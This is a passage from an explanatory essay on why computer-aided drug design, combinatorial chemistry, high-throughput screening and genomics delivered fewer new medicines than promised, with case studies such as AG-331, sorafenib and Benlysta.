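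The design of Vertex's protease inhibitor, amprenavir, is the most clearly documented. Its chemists chose the central part of the molecule so that it would bond to a particular water molecule in the enzyme's pocket, searched a database of crystal structures to check that it would naturally take the right shape, then confirmed both points in crystals. Vertex solved the enzyme's structure in 1992 and had a candidate by 1993, after about a year of design. Trials began in February 1995, and the drug won approval in 1999, about six years after Vertex had its candidate. Nash reports that the molecules the computer proposed were often far from a perfect fit, and that Vertex made thousands of variants of the best one. Protease inhibitors greatly helped patients. After doctors began combining them with older drugs, the US death rate from HIV fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997.

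Zanamivir, a flu drug approved in 1999, comes closest to the ideal of designing a drug to fit the structure of its target. Peter Colman's group in Australia had solved the structure of neuraminidase, an enzyme the virus needs to escape from infected cells, with a weak inhibitor in its pocket. The researchers used a program called GRID, which moves a small chemical group from point to point through a pocket and calculates the energy at each. They found that a positively charged group at one position would bind well to two negatively charged amino acids nearby. Chemists put a strongly positive group there and obtained a Ki of 0.2 nanomolar. But the gut hardly absorbs molecules with the same group that made zanamivir bind so well, so patients have to inhale it. Roche's competing drug, oseltamivir, is a pill, and zanamivir's sales came to only £19 million in 2004.

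Imatinib turned a deadly form of leukaemia into a manageable disease and often appears in accounts of rational design, though the rational part was mainly the choice of target. That target, BCR-ABL, is an abnormal enzyme that is produced by two fused genes and drives the disease. Chemists at Ciba-Geigy, now part of Novartis, found their starting compound by screening for inhibitors of a different enzyme and improved it by making and testing variants. Crystallographers published the structure of the target with a close relative of imatinib in 2000, about two years after the first patients took the drug. The structure helped other chemists design successors for patients whose cancers had become resistant.

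### AG-331, the drug built atom by atom

In March 1992 Agouron announced a cancer compound called AG-331. Abate called it "dramatic validation" for a field some scientists viewed with scepticism in *Computer-Conceived Chemical Compounds Make A Debut*. Michael Varney, the company's computational chemist, said, "We truly built it, atom by atom."

In the 1993 seminar, Varney explained how his team designed an inhibitor of thymidylate synthase, an enzyme that cells need to make DNA. The chemists took a crystal structure of the enzyme with an older inhibitor in its pocket and deleted the inhibitor on the screen. Guided by GRID, they placed a pair of fused carbon rings in the empty space, then added groups to form hydrogen bonds and fill the gaps. Because they could not predict how tightly the new molecule would bind, they attached a group that made it dissolve in water, so that they could grow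 crystals with it even if it bound badly.

The compound bound, but weakly, and a crystal structure showed that it had pushed out a water molecule it was designed to bond with. Two more rounds of design improved it about 800-fold. The energies in the table were calculated with the formula above.

| Compound | K for the human enzyme (nanomolar) | Energy gained (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|
| First design | 1,600 | – |
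| One oxygen atom replaced by nitrogen | 34 | 2.4 |
| Two methyl groups added | 2 | 1.7 |

AG-331 was one of the optimised compounds from this work. Bernstein reported in the trade newsletter BioWorld that six mice with lymphoma lived an average of 55 days on the drug, against 25 days for 11 untreated mice. The company described this as a 216% increase in lifespan, but the increase from 25 to 55 days is about 120%.

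O'Dwyer, Laub and colleagues gave AG-331 to 29 patients (*Phase I trial of the thymidylate synthase inhibitor AG331*). In seven of them, a substance that builds up when the enzyme stops working rose to between 1.8 and 3.8 times its earlier level, so the drug was blocking its target. It also disturbed liver function, severely in both patients on the highest dose, and the researchers advised against larger trials on that dosing schedule. Koda (1999) reached the same conclusion from a second trial (*Phase I study of AG 331, a novel thymidylate synthase inhibitor*), and AG-331 went no further.

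Agouron had also designed Thymitaq, a structurally different inhibitor of the same enzyme. After encouraging early results, the company expected to apply for approval by the end of 1997, according to BioWorld, but it dropped the drug that year. Osborne (1997) reported that Thymitaq seemed to work against head, neck and liver cancers, but not well enough to improve on existing treatments. Another company, Eximias, took it into a large liver cancer trial. BioCentury's *Eximias' Thymitaq fails HCC Phase III* (2005) reported that it failed to extend survival. Patients did better on doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug from the 1970s.

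In the same year that it dropped Thymitaq, Agouron won approval for nelfinavir, an HIV protease inhibitor designed by similar methods. The outcomes differed because of the biology of the two targets. HIV depends on its protease, and patients have no such enzyme. Every dividing cell in the body needs thymidylate synthase, Thymitaq's target, and older drugs already blocked it, so a new inhibitor had to be better than those drugs, not just bind well.

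### What the method delivered

Computer-aided design finds molecules that bind, often with much less laboratory work. Sliwoski and colleagues describe a comparison at the drug company Pharmacia, which was looking for compounds to block an enzyme implicated in diabetes. Of 365 compounds selected by computer, 127 blocked the enzyme (35%). Automated laboratory tests of 400,000 compounds found 81 hits (0.02%). Scientists at Biogen Idec identified 87 hits by computer, and the best was identical to a compound that Eli Lilly had found by laboratory screening and developed further.

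But a hit comes near the start of drug discovery. Sliwoski and colleagues note that most hits from virtual screening bind only at micromolar concentrations, about a thousand times more weakly than a finished drug. Drugs can still fail long after chemists have closed that gap. In 2006 Clark described two compounds from virtual screening that had reached trials. One, for anxiety, did not beat a placebo in its Phase III trial. The other reached human trials quickly, about 28 months after the project began, but some twenty years later, under the name vidofludimus, it was still in Phase III trials for multiple sclerosis.

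It is hard to say how much the method has helped overall. Specialists who use it wrote most of the lists of its successes, and these lists leave out projects where modelling made no difference. Nearly every large company adopted it within a few years, so there is no similar group of companies without it for comparison. The list of drugs credited to it has grown and now includes crizotinib for lung cancer, approved in 2011, and grazoprevir for hepatitis C, approved in 2016, according to *From Traditional Ethnopharmacology to Modern Natural Drug Discovery*.

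None of this shows up in the industry's productivity. If the number of drugs per dollar halved every nine years, it fell by almost four-fifths in the two decades after the Fortune cover. The decline might have been worse without computers, but the promised revolution did not happen. *Tantalising technology*, by a drug-industry columnist, observed that many people felt they had bought "fancy special effects" instead of a working technology. It added that they had perhaps mostly sold it to themselves, because the methods had improved.

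Andreas Bender, a Cambridge chemist, gives the main reason for the gap in a slide from *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*: "a ligand is not a drug". A ligand is any molecule that binds to the target. To be a drug, it must also get into the blood, stay there long enough, do little harm and act on a target that matters to the disease. The 1980s methods mainly addressed binding, though the Hansch equation also helped somewhat with absorption. Sometimes, as with zanamivir, improving binding made another requirement harder to meet.

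### How many of the old limits remain

Two of the technical obstacles of the 1980s have shrunk a great deal. One was the lack of protein structures. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and since 2022 DeepMind and its partners have offered free predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Many are accurate enough to start a design project, including some for membrane proteins that crystallographers had struggled with. However, a prediction usually shows only one shape, and a protein's pocket can change when a drug enters it, as carbonic anhydrase's does.

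AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts the combined structure of a protein and a drug molecule. On a set of 428 crystal structures, it placed the molecule within two ångströms of its true position in about three-quarters of cases, without being given the protein's shape. A standard docking program that was given the shape did so in about half. Other researchers found in 2025 that such models do noticeably worse on pockets unlike those in their training data, which are often the pockets that most interest a company working on a new target.

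The other obstacle was binding energy. Chemists improving a lead rarely need its total binding energy. They need to know whether compound B will bind better than compound A, and a technique called free energy perturbation calculates that difference directly. A simulation gradually turns A into B, once inside the pocket and once in plain water:

ΔG(B) − ΔG(A) = ΔG(A→B in the pocket) − ΔG(A→B in water)

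Because compounds A and B are nearly the same, most of the large, uncertain terms cancel. The idea dates from the 1980s, but in 2006 Clark found that only a few specialists used it and expected little change soon. He was wrong, because processors got faster and models of the forces between atoms improved. In a 2015 test on about 200 compounds and eight proteins, the average error was about 1.1 kcal/mol, a sixfold error in binding strength. That is close to the practical limit, since laboratories measuring the same compounds often differ by three- to fivefold. Newer machine-learning models such as Boltz-2, released in 2025, approach this accuracy on some test sets in seconds instead of hours. Errors are larger when the compounds differ greatly, when the protein is very flexible, or when there is no reliable starting structure.

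These tools would have helped Agouron's chemists a lot in 1992. The chemists could have calculated the effect of swapping the oxygen atom for nitrogen before making the compound, and perhaps skipped a round or two of synthesis and crystallography. But the molecule would still have blocked thymidylate synthase and damaged the liver, and the mouse study they relied on did not show the liver damage.

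## Why did making and screening millions of compounds not yield more drugs?

Drug designers of the 1980s hoped to make fewer compounds and choose them better. In the 1990s most large drug companies instead set out to make as many compounds as they could and test them all. Combinatorial chemistry, which joins sets of building blocks in every possible combination, would supply the compounds. High-throughput screening, in which robots run hundreds of thousands of small tests, would find the ones that worked.

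The screening machines came first. *Screening and identification of novel biologically active natural compounds* attributes them to the combination of plastic plates with 96 small wells, genetic engineering that let biologists produce a target protein in quantity, and affordable personal computers that could handle the results. A company could now test its whole compound collection against a new target in under three months, but that collection was often small. A chemist using traditional methods made only 40 to 50 new compounds a year, according to *The rise, fall and revival of combinatorial chemistry* (Nachrichten aus der Chemie, 2022). György Dormán, who wrote that article, was chief scientist at a Hungarian company that sold compound libraries.

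### A million compounds from 300 reactions

*Mixture-Based Combinatorial Libraries from Small Individual Peptide Libraries* traces combinatorial chemistry to Bruce Merrifield's 1963 method for making peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Merrifield attached the first amino acid of a chain to a solid support, so that he could add the next one and wash away the leftover chemicals without losing the product. In the 1980s Árpád Furka, a chemist in Budapest, developed split-and-pool synthesis, which uses such supports to make enormous mixtures of peptides.

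Suppose a chemist has 100 building blocks and a large batch of plastic beads. She divides the beads among 100 vessels and attaches a different block in each. Then she pools the beads, mixes them, divides them among 100 vessels again and attaches a second block. A third round gives

100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 compounds from 3 × 100 = 300 reactions

Making the same compounds in separate vessels would take 100 + 100² + 100³ = 1,010,100 reactions, even if she reused every intermediate.

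Each bead goes into only one vessel per round, so all the molecules on it are the same. But the beads are distributed among the vessels at random, so some combinations never form. With N beads and M possible combinations, the expected share of missing compounds is about e^(−N/M). If a million compounds are possible, a million beads would miss about 37% of them, and three million beads would miss about 5%.

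The harder problem was to find out which compound an active bead carried. Furka could read the sequence of a peptide, but chemists had no such method for most other molecules. One workaround was to keep the 100 batches from the last round apart, so that the 10,000 compounds in each shared their final block. The chemist tests all the batches, remakes the most active one as 100 smaller batches that each share their second block as well, tests those, and then makes and tests the 100 single compounds in the best of them. This takes only 300 tests, but the early ones are unreliable. If compounds start to come out of solution above a total concentration of 100 micromolar, each of the 10,000 can be present at only 10 nanomolar, and a typical hit needs about a hundred times that to have a visible effect. Thousands of weak compounds together can also give a stronger signal than a batch with one good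 compound in it.

By 2000 most library makers had therefore switched from mixtures to parallel synthesis, in which a robot runs each reaction in its own vessel and produces one known compound. They had also moved beyond peptides, which the gut digests. *Exploring chemical space for “druglike” small molecules in the age of AI* dates the first combinatorial library of small molecules to 1992, when Barry Bunin and Jonathan Ellman made a set of benzodiazepines, the chemical family that includes Valium.

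### From plate to confirmed hit

In a typical screen, a robot fills most wells of a plate with the target enzyme, one compound from the library and a substance that glows when the enzyme acts on it. If a well stays dark, the compound may have blocked the enzyme. A few wells contain no compound and others contain a known inhibitor, so that the computer can scale the other readings between these two extremes. Later plates had 384 or 1,536 wells, and the fastest systems produced up to 100,000 readings a day, enough to test a million compounds in ten days.

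Each compound usually gets one test at one concentration, and the readings vary by chance. A common rule is to call a compound a hit if its reading lies more than three standard deviations from the average. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 0.135% of inactive compounds will pass by luck. Suppose that a library of a million compounds contains 100 that really block the enzyme, and that the screen catches 80 of them:

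false hits = 0.00135 × 999,900 ≈ 1,350
share of hits that are real = 80 / (80 + 1,350) ≈ 5.6%

A second test of the 1,430 hits removes nearly all the false ones, because only about two of them will pass again by chance. It also removes another 16 of the real ones, leaving 64 of the original 100.

Repeating a test doesn't catch compounds that mislead it in the same way every time. Some glow or absorb light, some clump into tiny particles that soak up the enzyme, and some react chemically with almost any protein. Chemists look for these by retesting the hits in an assay that uses a different signal, and by checking that the effect grows smoothly with concentration. Since about 2010 they have also had lists of chemical structures that often interfere with assays, known as PAINS (pan-assay interference compounds). Newman and Cragg (2020), in *Natural Products as Sources of New Drugs over the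 Nearly Four Decades*, cite resveratrol, from red wine, and curcumin, from turmeric, as false leads on which scientists have published a great many papers. They also warn against automatic filters, since a few compounds that the PAINS lists would reject have turned out to be useful.

Screens on living cells also produce false positives. The National Research Council's *Technological Challenges in Antibiotic Discovery and Development* (2014) notes that compounds that kill bacteria often do so through general toxicity, which would harm the patient too.

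GSK, a British drug company, ran a typical modern screen to find treatments for drug-resistant *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. According to *The repurposing of Tebipenem pivoxil as alternative therapy for severe gastrointestinal infections*, its scientists tested about 1.7 million compounds on the bacteria at 10 micromolar, then retested those that worked. They tested the confirmed compounds at several concentrations, kept those that worked below 1 micromolar, and tried these on two strains from patients in Vietnam. That left 2,269 compounds in seven classes. The one they proposed as a treatment, tebipenem, was an antibiotic that doctors in Japan were already giving to children.

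### What the industry expected

Proponents promised that testing more molecules would end the productivity crisis by covering more of the chemical possibilities. Companies would need this wider coverage because geneticists were expected to give them between 1,000 and 3,000 new targets. In the trade magazine *Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News*, Dimond recalls that in about 2000 many people believed the technologies for making and screening compounds would create scores of drug candidates. Investors funded new companies on that belief.

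Scientists who ran the screens later distanced themselves from the promise of mass screening. McGee interviewed several of them for the magazine *Drug Discovery & Development*. Alastair Binnie of Bristol-Myers Squibb said that someone had sold the industry a "very seductive dream", in which making and testing enough compounds would replace years of chemistry and pharmacology. Bruce Koch of Roche said the vision was that hits would need only minor changes to become candidates, but that Roche had never shared it. Martyn Banks, also of Bristol-Myers Squibb, called the idea "the mantra of the time" and said he never understood why people believed it. Companies did act on the prediction, though, and these scientists were speaking after the disappointment, when few people wanted to be associated with it.

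In the 1990s and early 2000s, many large companies closed their natural-product programmes, which searched for drugs in soil microbes, plants and sea creatures, and sold or broke up their collections of extracts, according to *A Historical Overview of Natural Products in Drug Discovery*. An extract is a mixture of many substances, and a chemist may need months to find the active one, while a screening campaign lasted under three months. Companies gave up natural products for this faster but untested source of drugs, yet about a third of the small-molecule drugs approved between 1981 and 2006 were natural products or close derivatives of them.

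### Seventy screens against bacteria

GSK carried out the best-documented trial of the new approach. Between 1995 and 2001, it screened its compound collection for new kinds of antibiotic, testing the compounds against bacterial proteins, many of them newly discovered through genome sequencing. *Rapid Analysis of Pharmacology for Infectious Diseases* (Hopkins, Bickerton and colleagues, 2011) summarises the results, which GSK's scientists published in 2007.

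| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Bacterial targets studied | over 300 |
| Targets that bacteria cannot live without | 160 |
| Targets screened | 70 |
| Screens that produced hits | 16 |
| Screens that produced a lead | 5 |
| Lead series still in progress in 2007 | 1 |

*Towards new business models for R&D for novel antibiotics* (Gupta et al., 2011), co-authored by David Payne of GSK, gives the same totals for GSK's screens but describes three of the 70 as tests on whole bacteria instead of single proteins. Five of GSK's 70 screens succeeded, or 7%. Pfizer did no better, with four leads from 62 screens. A GSK presentation to the Foundation for Science and Technology (2014) put the industry's average success rate across all diseases at 80%.

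So and colleagues also report an estimate that a company would need 2,066 screens to get one new kind of antibiotic, compared with 24 screens per drug in other fields. The difference in lead rates explains only part of this 86-fold gap. If about 7% of antibacterial screens produce a lead, 2,066 screens would give about 148 leads, while in other fields, at 80%, 24 screens would give about 19. By these figures, antibacterial screens were about eleven times less likely to produce a lead, and each lead was nearly eight times less likely to become a drug.

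Bacteria are unusually hard to attack in this way. Many have two membranes and pumps that expel foreign molecules, so a compound that blocks an enzyme in a test tube may never reach it in a living cell. Companies had also built their compound libraries for human targets. *Antibacterial Discovery* calls it a "fatal assumption" that these libraries contained anything like an antibiotic, since antibiotics are often larger and more complex than the molecules chemists usually make. Hopkins and colleagues add that most successful antibiotics hit several bacterial proteins at once. Penicillin and its relatives, for example, have to block at least two. The genome projects looked for single proteins that bacteria need, so they missed many of the targets of existing antibiotics.

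Better libraries have not solved this problem. *48,015 → 0* (Bradford, 2024) describes a screen by GARDP, a non-profit that develops antibiotics. Three Japanese companies supplied 48,015 compounds, and the scientists had applied recent rules to most of them to predict which would get into bacteria and stay there. They tested the compounds on living bacteria of two highly resistant species. Two hits were confirmed, but neither was good enough to become a lead. GARDP has since screened 192,000 compounds and almost 4,000 natural extracts.

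The GSK figures prove that high-throughput screening failed against bacteria, though people often cite them as proof that it failed in general. In other fields, screens usually gave chemists compounds to work on, and the causes of the shortage of new drugs came later in the development process.

### Sorafenib and the count of combinatorial drugs

Newman and Cragg have counted the sources of new drugs for more than twenty years. Of the 1,881 drugs approved worldwide between January 1981 and September 2019, they trace only two or three to a combinatorial library. They count two in their abstract, one of which they call a little speculative, and in the text they add vemurafenib, a melanoma drug that chemists built up from a much smaller molecule, as a variation on the method. Comparing these few drugs with all 1,881 somewhat understates the method's success, because the total includes vaccines,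 antibodies and many drugs older than combinatorial chemistry. But by 2019 the method had been in use for almost thirty years, long enough for many more of its products to have reached patients.

Sorafenib, a cancer drug, is the undisputed entry on the list. In 1995 the German company Bayer and its American partner Onyx began screening for compounds that block Raf-1, an enzyme in a chain of signals that makes cells divide. They tested about 200,000 compounds. The hit they chose was weak, needing a concentration of 17 micromolar to halve the enzyme's activity. Adding one methyl group made it ten times as potent, but more changes of that kind did not improve it further.

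The chemists then used combinatorial methods to make about 1,000 relatives of the hit, varying both ends of the molecule at the same time. One of these had a new ring at one end and was slightly more potent than any compound they already had. They might well have missed it if they had changed one part at a time. They went back to ordinary medicinal chemistry and arrived at sorafenib, which halved the enzyme's activity at 6 nanomolar, about 1/2,800 of the concentration the original hit needed. Trials in people began in 2000, and the FDA approved the drug for advanced kidney cancer in December 2005. In the main trial, the disease took a median of 5.5 months to progress in patients on sorafenib, against 2.8 months in those on a placebo.

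Sorafenib took eleven years from first screen to approval, which was quick by the industry's standards. Its starting point came from an ordinary screen, and a combinatorial library got the chemists past an obstacle halfway through. Blocking Raf-1 may not be the main reason the drug works, because it also blocks the receptors through which tumours stimulate the growth of blood vessels, and kidney tumours depend heavily on these.

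The second of the two drugs on the list, ataluren, may have started as a false positive. In some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a misplaced "stop" signal in a gene makes cells abandon a muscle protein half-made. The US company PTC Therapeutics looked for compounds that would make cells ignore the signal. It put the same kind of error into the gene for luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, and searched for compounds that made cells with that gene light up. In 2009 scientists at the US National Institutes of Health reported that ataluren binds to luciferase and protects it from breaking down, which would make the cells glow whether or not they were ignoring the signal. PTC disagreed and pointed to other tests in which the drug worked. The European Union gave ataluren a conditional approval in 2014 but declined to renew it in 2025, after further trials failed to confirm a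 benefit.

Newman and Cragg consider the method unmatched for improving an active molecule once chemists have found one, which is how Bayer used it.

### What was wrong with the molecules

The early libraries consisted mostly of poor compounds. Dormán, who helped to sell these libraries, says the compounds were flat, too greasy, and similar to each other because most suppliers used the same few easy reactions. OpenEye, which sells molecular-modelling software and so competes with screening, argues in a blog post that companies filled their collections with millions of "useless, barely soluble molecules". David Rees, who had promoted combinatorial chemistry at large companies before he joined the British firm Astex, told Dimond that the method made heavy, greasy compounds, which rarely make good drugs.

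Their weight follows from the arithmetic of joining blocks. Three building blocks that each weigh 200 daltons (a dalton is about the mass of a hydrogen atom) lose two water molecules, of 18 daltons each, when they join:

3 × 200 − 2 × 18 = 564

In 1997 Christopher Lipinski and his colleagues at Pfizer published a rule of thumb that would have flagged such a molecule. They took more than 2,000 compounds that had reached Phase II, which suggested that patients could absorb them, and looked for limits that about 90% met. Chemists call it the rule of five because all the limits are multiples of five.

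| Property | Limit | Problem above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular weight | 500 daltons | Large molecules cross membranes slowly |
| log P (preference for fat over water) | 5 | Greasy molecules dissolve poorly in the gut |
| Hydrogen-bond donors | 5 | The molecule clings to water and resists entering a fatty membrane |
| Hydrogen-bond acceptors | 10 | The same |

A compound that breaks two or more limits will probably be hard to absorb as a pill. The rule applies only to absorption, so a compound can satisfy all of it and still be toxic or useless. It also has many exceptions. Newman and Cragg complain that chemists forget the last part of Lipinski's paper, which exempts natural products and any molecule that the body's transport proteins carry into cells. They cite a list from the drug company AbbVie of twelve oral drugs that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2016, with molecular weights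 from 531 to 894. Six of them treat hepatitis C and were among the most valuable drugs of the decade.

Tests on an isolated protein could not show whether a compound would be absorbed, be destroyed by the liver, or harm other proteins. Chemists who ranked hits by potency alone tended to pick big, greasy compounds, because grease helps a molecule stick to all kinds of proteins. They then spent years trying to fix the problems this caused.

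The argument for larger libraries was also weaker than it sounded. Chemists often estimate that about 10^60 molecules of drug-like size could exist. A library of a million compounds covers one part in 10^54 of them, and a library a thousand times larger covers one part in 10^51. Both fractions are tiny, so which compounds a library contains matters far more than how many.

Companies changed their approach within a few years. *Exploring chemical space* reports that general-purpose discovery libraries fell from 57% of combinatorial libraries in 1992–97 to 21% in 1999, as chemists turned to libraries aimed at a particular target or a known lead. Newman and Cragg find that most libraries now contain 100 to about 3,000 compounds, many with the three-dimensional shapes typical of natural products. Before making compounds, chemists use software to reject those that would probably dissolve poorly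 or damage the liver. Dormán recalls that the word "combinatorial" became taboo, and that chemists renamed the technique "high-throughput synthesis".

Astex went furthest in the other direction, towards fewer and smaller molecules. Its chemists screen fragments of only 150 to 200 daltons and build the good ones up into drugs with the help of crystal structures. Perhaps a billion molecules of that size can exist, far fewer than at larger sizes, so a thousand fragments sample the possibilities much better than a million larger compounds do. Fragments bind weakly, and the method works best on proteins that crystallise. OpenEye's blog post listed the method among the industry's fads, but it has since contributed to several approved drugs, including venetoclax for leukaemia.

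### Did screening produce only one drug?

The same blog post contains a claim that critics often repeat, that high-throughput screening has produced "only one drug" in its whole history. A reader replied in the comments that nearly every drug of the previous ten years had started in a screen, but both claims are wrong.

The critics' version is nearly true if "discovered" means that a compound went from the screening plate to the pharmacy unchanged. Philip Tagari of Amgen told McGee that such a compound was "still a great rarity". But whatever the method, the first compound found hardly ever becomes the drug unchanged. Screens supply starting points, and if finding one counts as discovery, the claim is plainly false. Of the 113 drugs with a new mechanism that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2013, three scientists at the Swiss company Novartis traced 18 to high-throughput screens against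 a chosen target. The reader's version is also false, because those 18 are only about a quarter of the small-molecule drugs in the group. The critics may have confused screening with combinatorial chemistry, since people tend to speak of the two together. For years sorafenib was the only drug on Newman and Cragg's list of those that came from combinatorial chemistry.

McGee cites an industry survey by the consultant Sandra Fox that found 104 molecules from screening in trials or on the market in October 2005. A year earlier, it had found 74 in trials. The companies reported these numbers anonymously and had reason to be generous about which molecules they credited to screening. Still, we would expect such a rise if the investments of the 1990s were only then beginning to yield results.

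Dasatinib shows what a good screen can do. Bristol-Myers Squibb launched it in 2006 for leukaemia patients whose cancer has become resistant to imatinib. The compound it was developed from had been in the company's store since 1974. A 1997 screen against one enzyme identified that compound, and researchers noticed that it might work better against another. Nobody would have tested it without a compound store and a screening robot. *On drug discovery against infectious diseases and academic medicinal chemistry contributions* notes that chemists often made the compounds behind successful drugs long before screens revealed their use.

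Ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, came from a screen of about 228,000 compounds at Vertex. The company's scientists tested the compounds on cells carrying patients' faulty protein, rather than on the isolated protein, and looked for ones that let charged particles flow through the protein again. Geneticists had already proved that the faulty protein causes the disease, so a compound that repaired it in the cells had a good chance of helping patients. The FDA approved ivacaftor in 2012, and it is now one of the three ingredients of Trikafta.

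### Targets or effects

Most screens in the 1990s tested compounds against one chosen protein, an approach called target-based discovery. In the older approach, phenotypic discovery, researchers look for a useful effect in cells or animals and work out the explanation later. Two studies of where new drugs came from seem to support opposite conclusions about which approach works better.

In 2011 two researchers sorted the 259 drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008 by how they were discovered. Their tables are reproduced in the University of Trieste lecture slides *Come vengono scoperti i nuovi farmaci* ("How new drugs are discovered"). Seventy-five of the drugs were first in class, meaning they worked in a new way, and 50 of those were small molecules. Phenotypic methods produced 28 of the 50 and target-based methods 17. Among drugs that followed an earlier one with the same mechanism,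 target-based methods produced 83 and phenotypic methods 30. The researchers suggested that the industry's focus on targets might be one cause of its high failure rate. They argued that a drug's benefit depends on exactly how it acts on its target, which a test for tight binding does not reveal.

The Novartis scientists reached a different result in 2014. Of the 113 first-in-class drugs they studied, they credited 78 to target-based methods and 33 to approaches that began without a target. The other two fit neither group.

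Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. The Novartis team counted antibodies and other biologics as target-based, since researchers nearly always design them against a known protein, while the earlier study put them in a separate category. The Novartis team also defined "phenotypic screening" more strictly, requiring that a large number of compounds be tested. For example, the earlier study lists varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, under phenotypic screening. The Novartis team put it in a separate group for drugs that began with a known compound, because chemists derived it from cytisine, a plant substance whose nicotine-like effects scientists had known about since 1912. That group contains 25 drugs, and only eight remain under phenotypic screening by the stricter definition.

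Even without the biologics, the Novartis data include 45 drugs from target-based methods and 32 from the rest, so the reversal does not depend on antibodies alone. The five extra years of data also matter. The median first-in-class drug took 22 years from the first relevant publication to approval, and companies adopted target-based methods only in the mid-1980s, so a study that stopped in 2008 would have included few of the resulting drugs. The 2011 study discussed such a delay but found little sign of it in its decade of data. The longer series suggests that its count stopped too early, though the three people who wrote the later study all worked for Novartis, which had invested heavily in targets.

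Neither study shows which method produces more drugs per dollar, because neither measured how much the industry spent on each. Target-based projects produced 45 of the 77 drugs, or 58%, so the two approaches were equally productive if those projects received 58% of spending on new small molecules. If they received 80%, which is plausible for the 1990s, the alternatives produced almost three times as many drugs per dollar. But many of the drugs from the alternatives came from compounds whose effects doctors and chemists had known for decades. Companies cannot repeat that success by spending more, because the number of such compounds is limited.

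The 2011 study's breakdown by disease is more useful than either total. Phenotypic methods led by seven to one for brain and nervous-system drugs and by seven to three for infections, while target-based methods led by five to three in cancer. Target-based discovery does well where biologists know which protein drives the disease, as they do for some cancers but hardly any psychiatric illnesses. Bradford cites a review of antibiotics approved since 2000, which found that only one came from a screen. This was bedaquiline, a tuberculosis drug discovered through a phenotypic screen that tested compounds on living bacteria.

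Research projects also switch from one approach to the other. Chemists at the drug company Schering-Plough were trying to block an enzyme that processes cholesterol when they noticed that one of their compounds lowered cholesterol in animals, and that this effect did not depend on blocking the enzyme. They stopped targeting the enzyme and pursued the effect instead. This work led to ezetimibe, which has been on the market since 2002. Other scientists at the company identified the protein it acts on only after that.

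Even when a drug is found by testing compounds on cells, knowing its target is a great help. ArQule, a pioneer of combinatorial chemistry, began developing its own drugs and found tivantinib by testing a small library on cancer cells. The company concluded that the drug worked by blocking a growth-signal receptor called c-MET, and took it into a Phase III trial in liver cancer patients whose tumours had a lot of that receptor. Other laboratories later found that it also killed cells without c-MET, by disrupting their internal skeleton. The trial failed in 2017.

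### What survives

Both technologies are now routine, but for narrower jobs than their promoters intended. Chemists use parallel synthesis to make dozens of variants of a lead at once. Companies screen in stages, testing part of their collection and using the results to choose the next part. They also use the screening robots to check leads for toxicity. Suppliers now use computers to list the molecules they could make by combining building blocks. The Ukrainian company Enamine offers a catalogue of tens of billions of molecules that it has never made but can usually assemble within a few weeks. Researchers search such catalogues with docking programs and order only the best-scoring compounds.

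Furka's mixtures have also returned, because chemists solved the problem of identifying the active molecule. To make a DNA-encoded library, they attach a short piece of DNA along with each building block, so every finished molecule carries a DNA record of how they made it. They then put the whole library into one tube with the target protein, wash away everything that doesn't stick to it, copy the remaining DNA and sequence it.

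Three rounds of synthesis with 1,000 building blocks each give a billion compounds. With a million copies of each, the library contains 10^15 molecules. At roughly 30,000 daltons per molecule, most of it DNA, it weighs about 50 micrograms. A conventional library with as many compounds would need a billion wells.

The method limits chemists to reactions that work in water and leave the DNA intact, and it requires a purified protein as the target. The test shows that a molecule binds to the protein, but not whether it blocks the protein's activity.

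GSK came close to fulfilling the hopes of the 1990s with one of these libraries. Its scientists searched billions of compounds for one that binds RIPK1, an enzyme involved in inflammation, and found a hit so potent and selective that it needed only small changes to become a drug candidate. In Phase II trials the drug blocked its target well, but patients with rheumatoid arthritis or ulcerative colitis improved no more on it than on a placebo.

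## Why did the human genome not produce a flood of new medicines?

GSK's RIPK1 inhibitor blocked its target but patients got no better, so the mistake was the choice of target. In the 1990s, many scientists and investors expected the human genome to prevent such mistakes. The genome contains the instructions for every protein in the body, so a complete list of human genes would include almost every possible drug target in the body.

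### Ten thousand targets

In 1996 Jürgen Drews, the head of research at the Swiss company Roche, counted the targets of all existing drugs and got 483. He also estimated how many more the genome would supply. His reasoning ran roughly as follows. About 100 common diseases matter most to medicine, perhaps ten genes contribute to each, and the protein that each gene encodes works with between three and ten others that a drug might act on:

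100 × 10 × 3 = 3,000
100 × 10 × 10 = 10,000

People in the industry usually quoted 5,000 to 10,000 targets, according to Drug Discovery News (2006). Reiss (2001), in *Drug discovery of the future*, forecast that the number of targets would grow at least tenfold and that validating them would become "a high-throughput process", as screening already had. The second forecast was bolder, because counting the proteins connected to a disease, as Drews's multiplication does, doesn't show how many of them would help a patient if a drug altered them.

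The number of drug targets has not even doubled. Bender contrasts Reiss's forecast with a 2017 count of about 667 human proteins targeted by approved drugs. Including targets in bacteria, viruses and other pathogens brings the total to just under 900.

The genome also turned out to contain only about 20,000 genes that encode proteins, far fewer than the 100,000 or so genes that companies were looking for in the mid-1990s. In 2002 Andrew Hopkins and Colin Groom of Pfizer estimated that only about 3,000 of those proteins have a pocket that a small molecule could fill. They also estimated, from experiments that switched off genes in mice, that about 3,000 genes affect disease. The two groups overlap only partly, which left 600 to 1,500 promising targets for pills.

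### What the alliances delivered

Drug companies paid for access to genes before anyone had finished sequencing the genome. Human Genome Sciences, a new company in Maryland, made the first big deal in May 1993 with SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK. SmithKline agreed to pay $125 million for the rights to medicines that came out of the sequencing. It had paid $100 million by the time the companies revised the deal in 1996. BioWorld reports that the new terms gave SmithKline an option to jointly develop some of Human Genome Sciences' drugs.

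In 2012, GSK bought Human Genome Sciences for about $3.6 billion, mainly to get full ownership of three drugs. Only one, Benlysta, both began with a gene sequence and succeeded. It is an antibody for lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body. Scientists at Human Genome Sciences had searched their sequences for relatives of a known inflammatory protein and found one that keeps antibody-producing cells alive. Benlysta blocks that protein. In one of the two main trials, 58% of patients on the higher dose improved, compared with 44% on a placebo. In the other, 43% improved, compared with 34%. The FDA approved Benlysta in 2011, 18 years after the alliance began, as the first new lupus drug in about half a century.

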